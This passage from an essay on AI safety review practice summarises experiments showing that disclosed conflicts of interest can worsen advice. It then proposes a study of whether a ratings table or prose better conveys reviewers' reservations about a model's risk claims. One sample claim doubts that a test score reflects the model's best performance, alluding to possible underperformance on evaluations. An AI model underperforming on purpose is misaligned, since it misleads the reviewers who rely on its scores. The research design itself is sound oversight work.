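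### When disclosure makes advice worse

A reviewer who discloses a conflict of interest expects readers to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested that expectation in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the volunteers whose advisers were paid more for high guesses knew about this conflict of interest.

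| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the suggestions by $4, so the guesses ended up higher than without disclosure. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that they felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

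In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow advice after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the advice less. But disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers with this choice tended to avoid conflicts if they had to disclose them.

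The coin experiment is very different from an AI safety review, where colleagues check the text and a reviewer's reputation lasts beyond one piece of advice. But it shows why disclosing a bias may not help readers who can't tell how large the bias is. METR avoids this problem by requiring anyone with a job offer from a company to withdraw from work on that company. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers argue more boldly after listing their doubts.

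### An experiment on reviewers' tables

A fairly simple experiment could test whether a table of ratings, like those METR publishes, conveys a reviewer's reservations better than a prose summary. Participants would be people who approve risky projects in hospitals, banks or energy companies but are not AI specialists. Each would read a one-page description of Model A and claims C1 to C5, and then an outside review.

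Every review would open with the same verdict, that a seriously damaging attack using Model A is very unlikely (0–10%) within twelve months. Half the participants would then get a serious reservation:

| Claim | Information | Reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2: the tasks cover the ways to give serious help | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| C3: Model A fails nearly all the tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
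| C4: the score reflects the model's best | Sufficient | Significant issue | Uncertain |
| C5: better tools will not overturn the result | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

The prose version would contain the same facts:

> The developer gave sufficient information about all four claims. Its reasoning for C2, C3 and C5 is sufficient, and we agree with those claims. We found a significant issue in its reasoning for C4, and we are uncertain whether C4 is true.

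The other half would get a mild reservation, again as either a table or prose. In this version, the reviewers agree with all four claims, and their only significant issue is that the developer gave too little information about C5. A computer would randomly assign participants to the four resulting groups.

Participants would keep the review in front of them, as a board would, and answer eight questions with known answers. Some would test whether they could find the reservation, for example by asking which claim the reviewers doubt. Others would test whether they understood it:

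- Could the developer resolve the issue just by explaining its evidence better?
- If C4 is false, is a score of 2 out of 40 still reassuring?

The main measure of accuracy would be the share of correct answers. Participants would also state how sure they were of each answer, because a format that makes mistaken readers more certain could do harm even if it raises the average score.

Finally, each participant would approve the release, restrict it to vetted customers or refuse it. No single choice is correct, but readers who understand the reviews should be more cautious about the serious reservation than the mild one. Suppose that 50% of table readers restrict or refuse the release after the serious version and 20% after the mild one, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose the figures for prose are 35% and 25%, a gap of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference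 between the formats at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

(2.8 ÷ 0.20)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 162

The test would have about 650 participants. Recruiting that many company directors would be difficult, so the researchers could use experienced managers and repeat the test with a smaller group of directors. The people who designed the table should not write the questions or score the answers, and the researchers should publish their analysis plan before they start.

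Readers given the table might answer more questions correctly but still approve the release just as often after the serious reservation as after the mild one. They would then have found the doubt about C4 but not realised how much depends on it. The next version to test would add one sentence below the table: "If C4 is false, the test score is weak evidence of what Model A can do."
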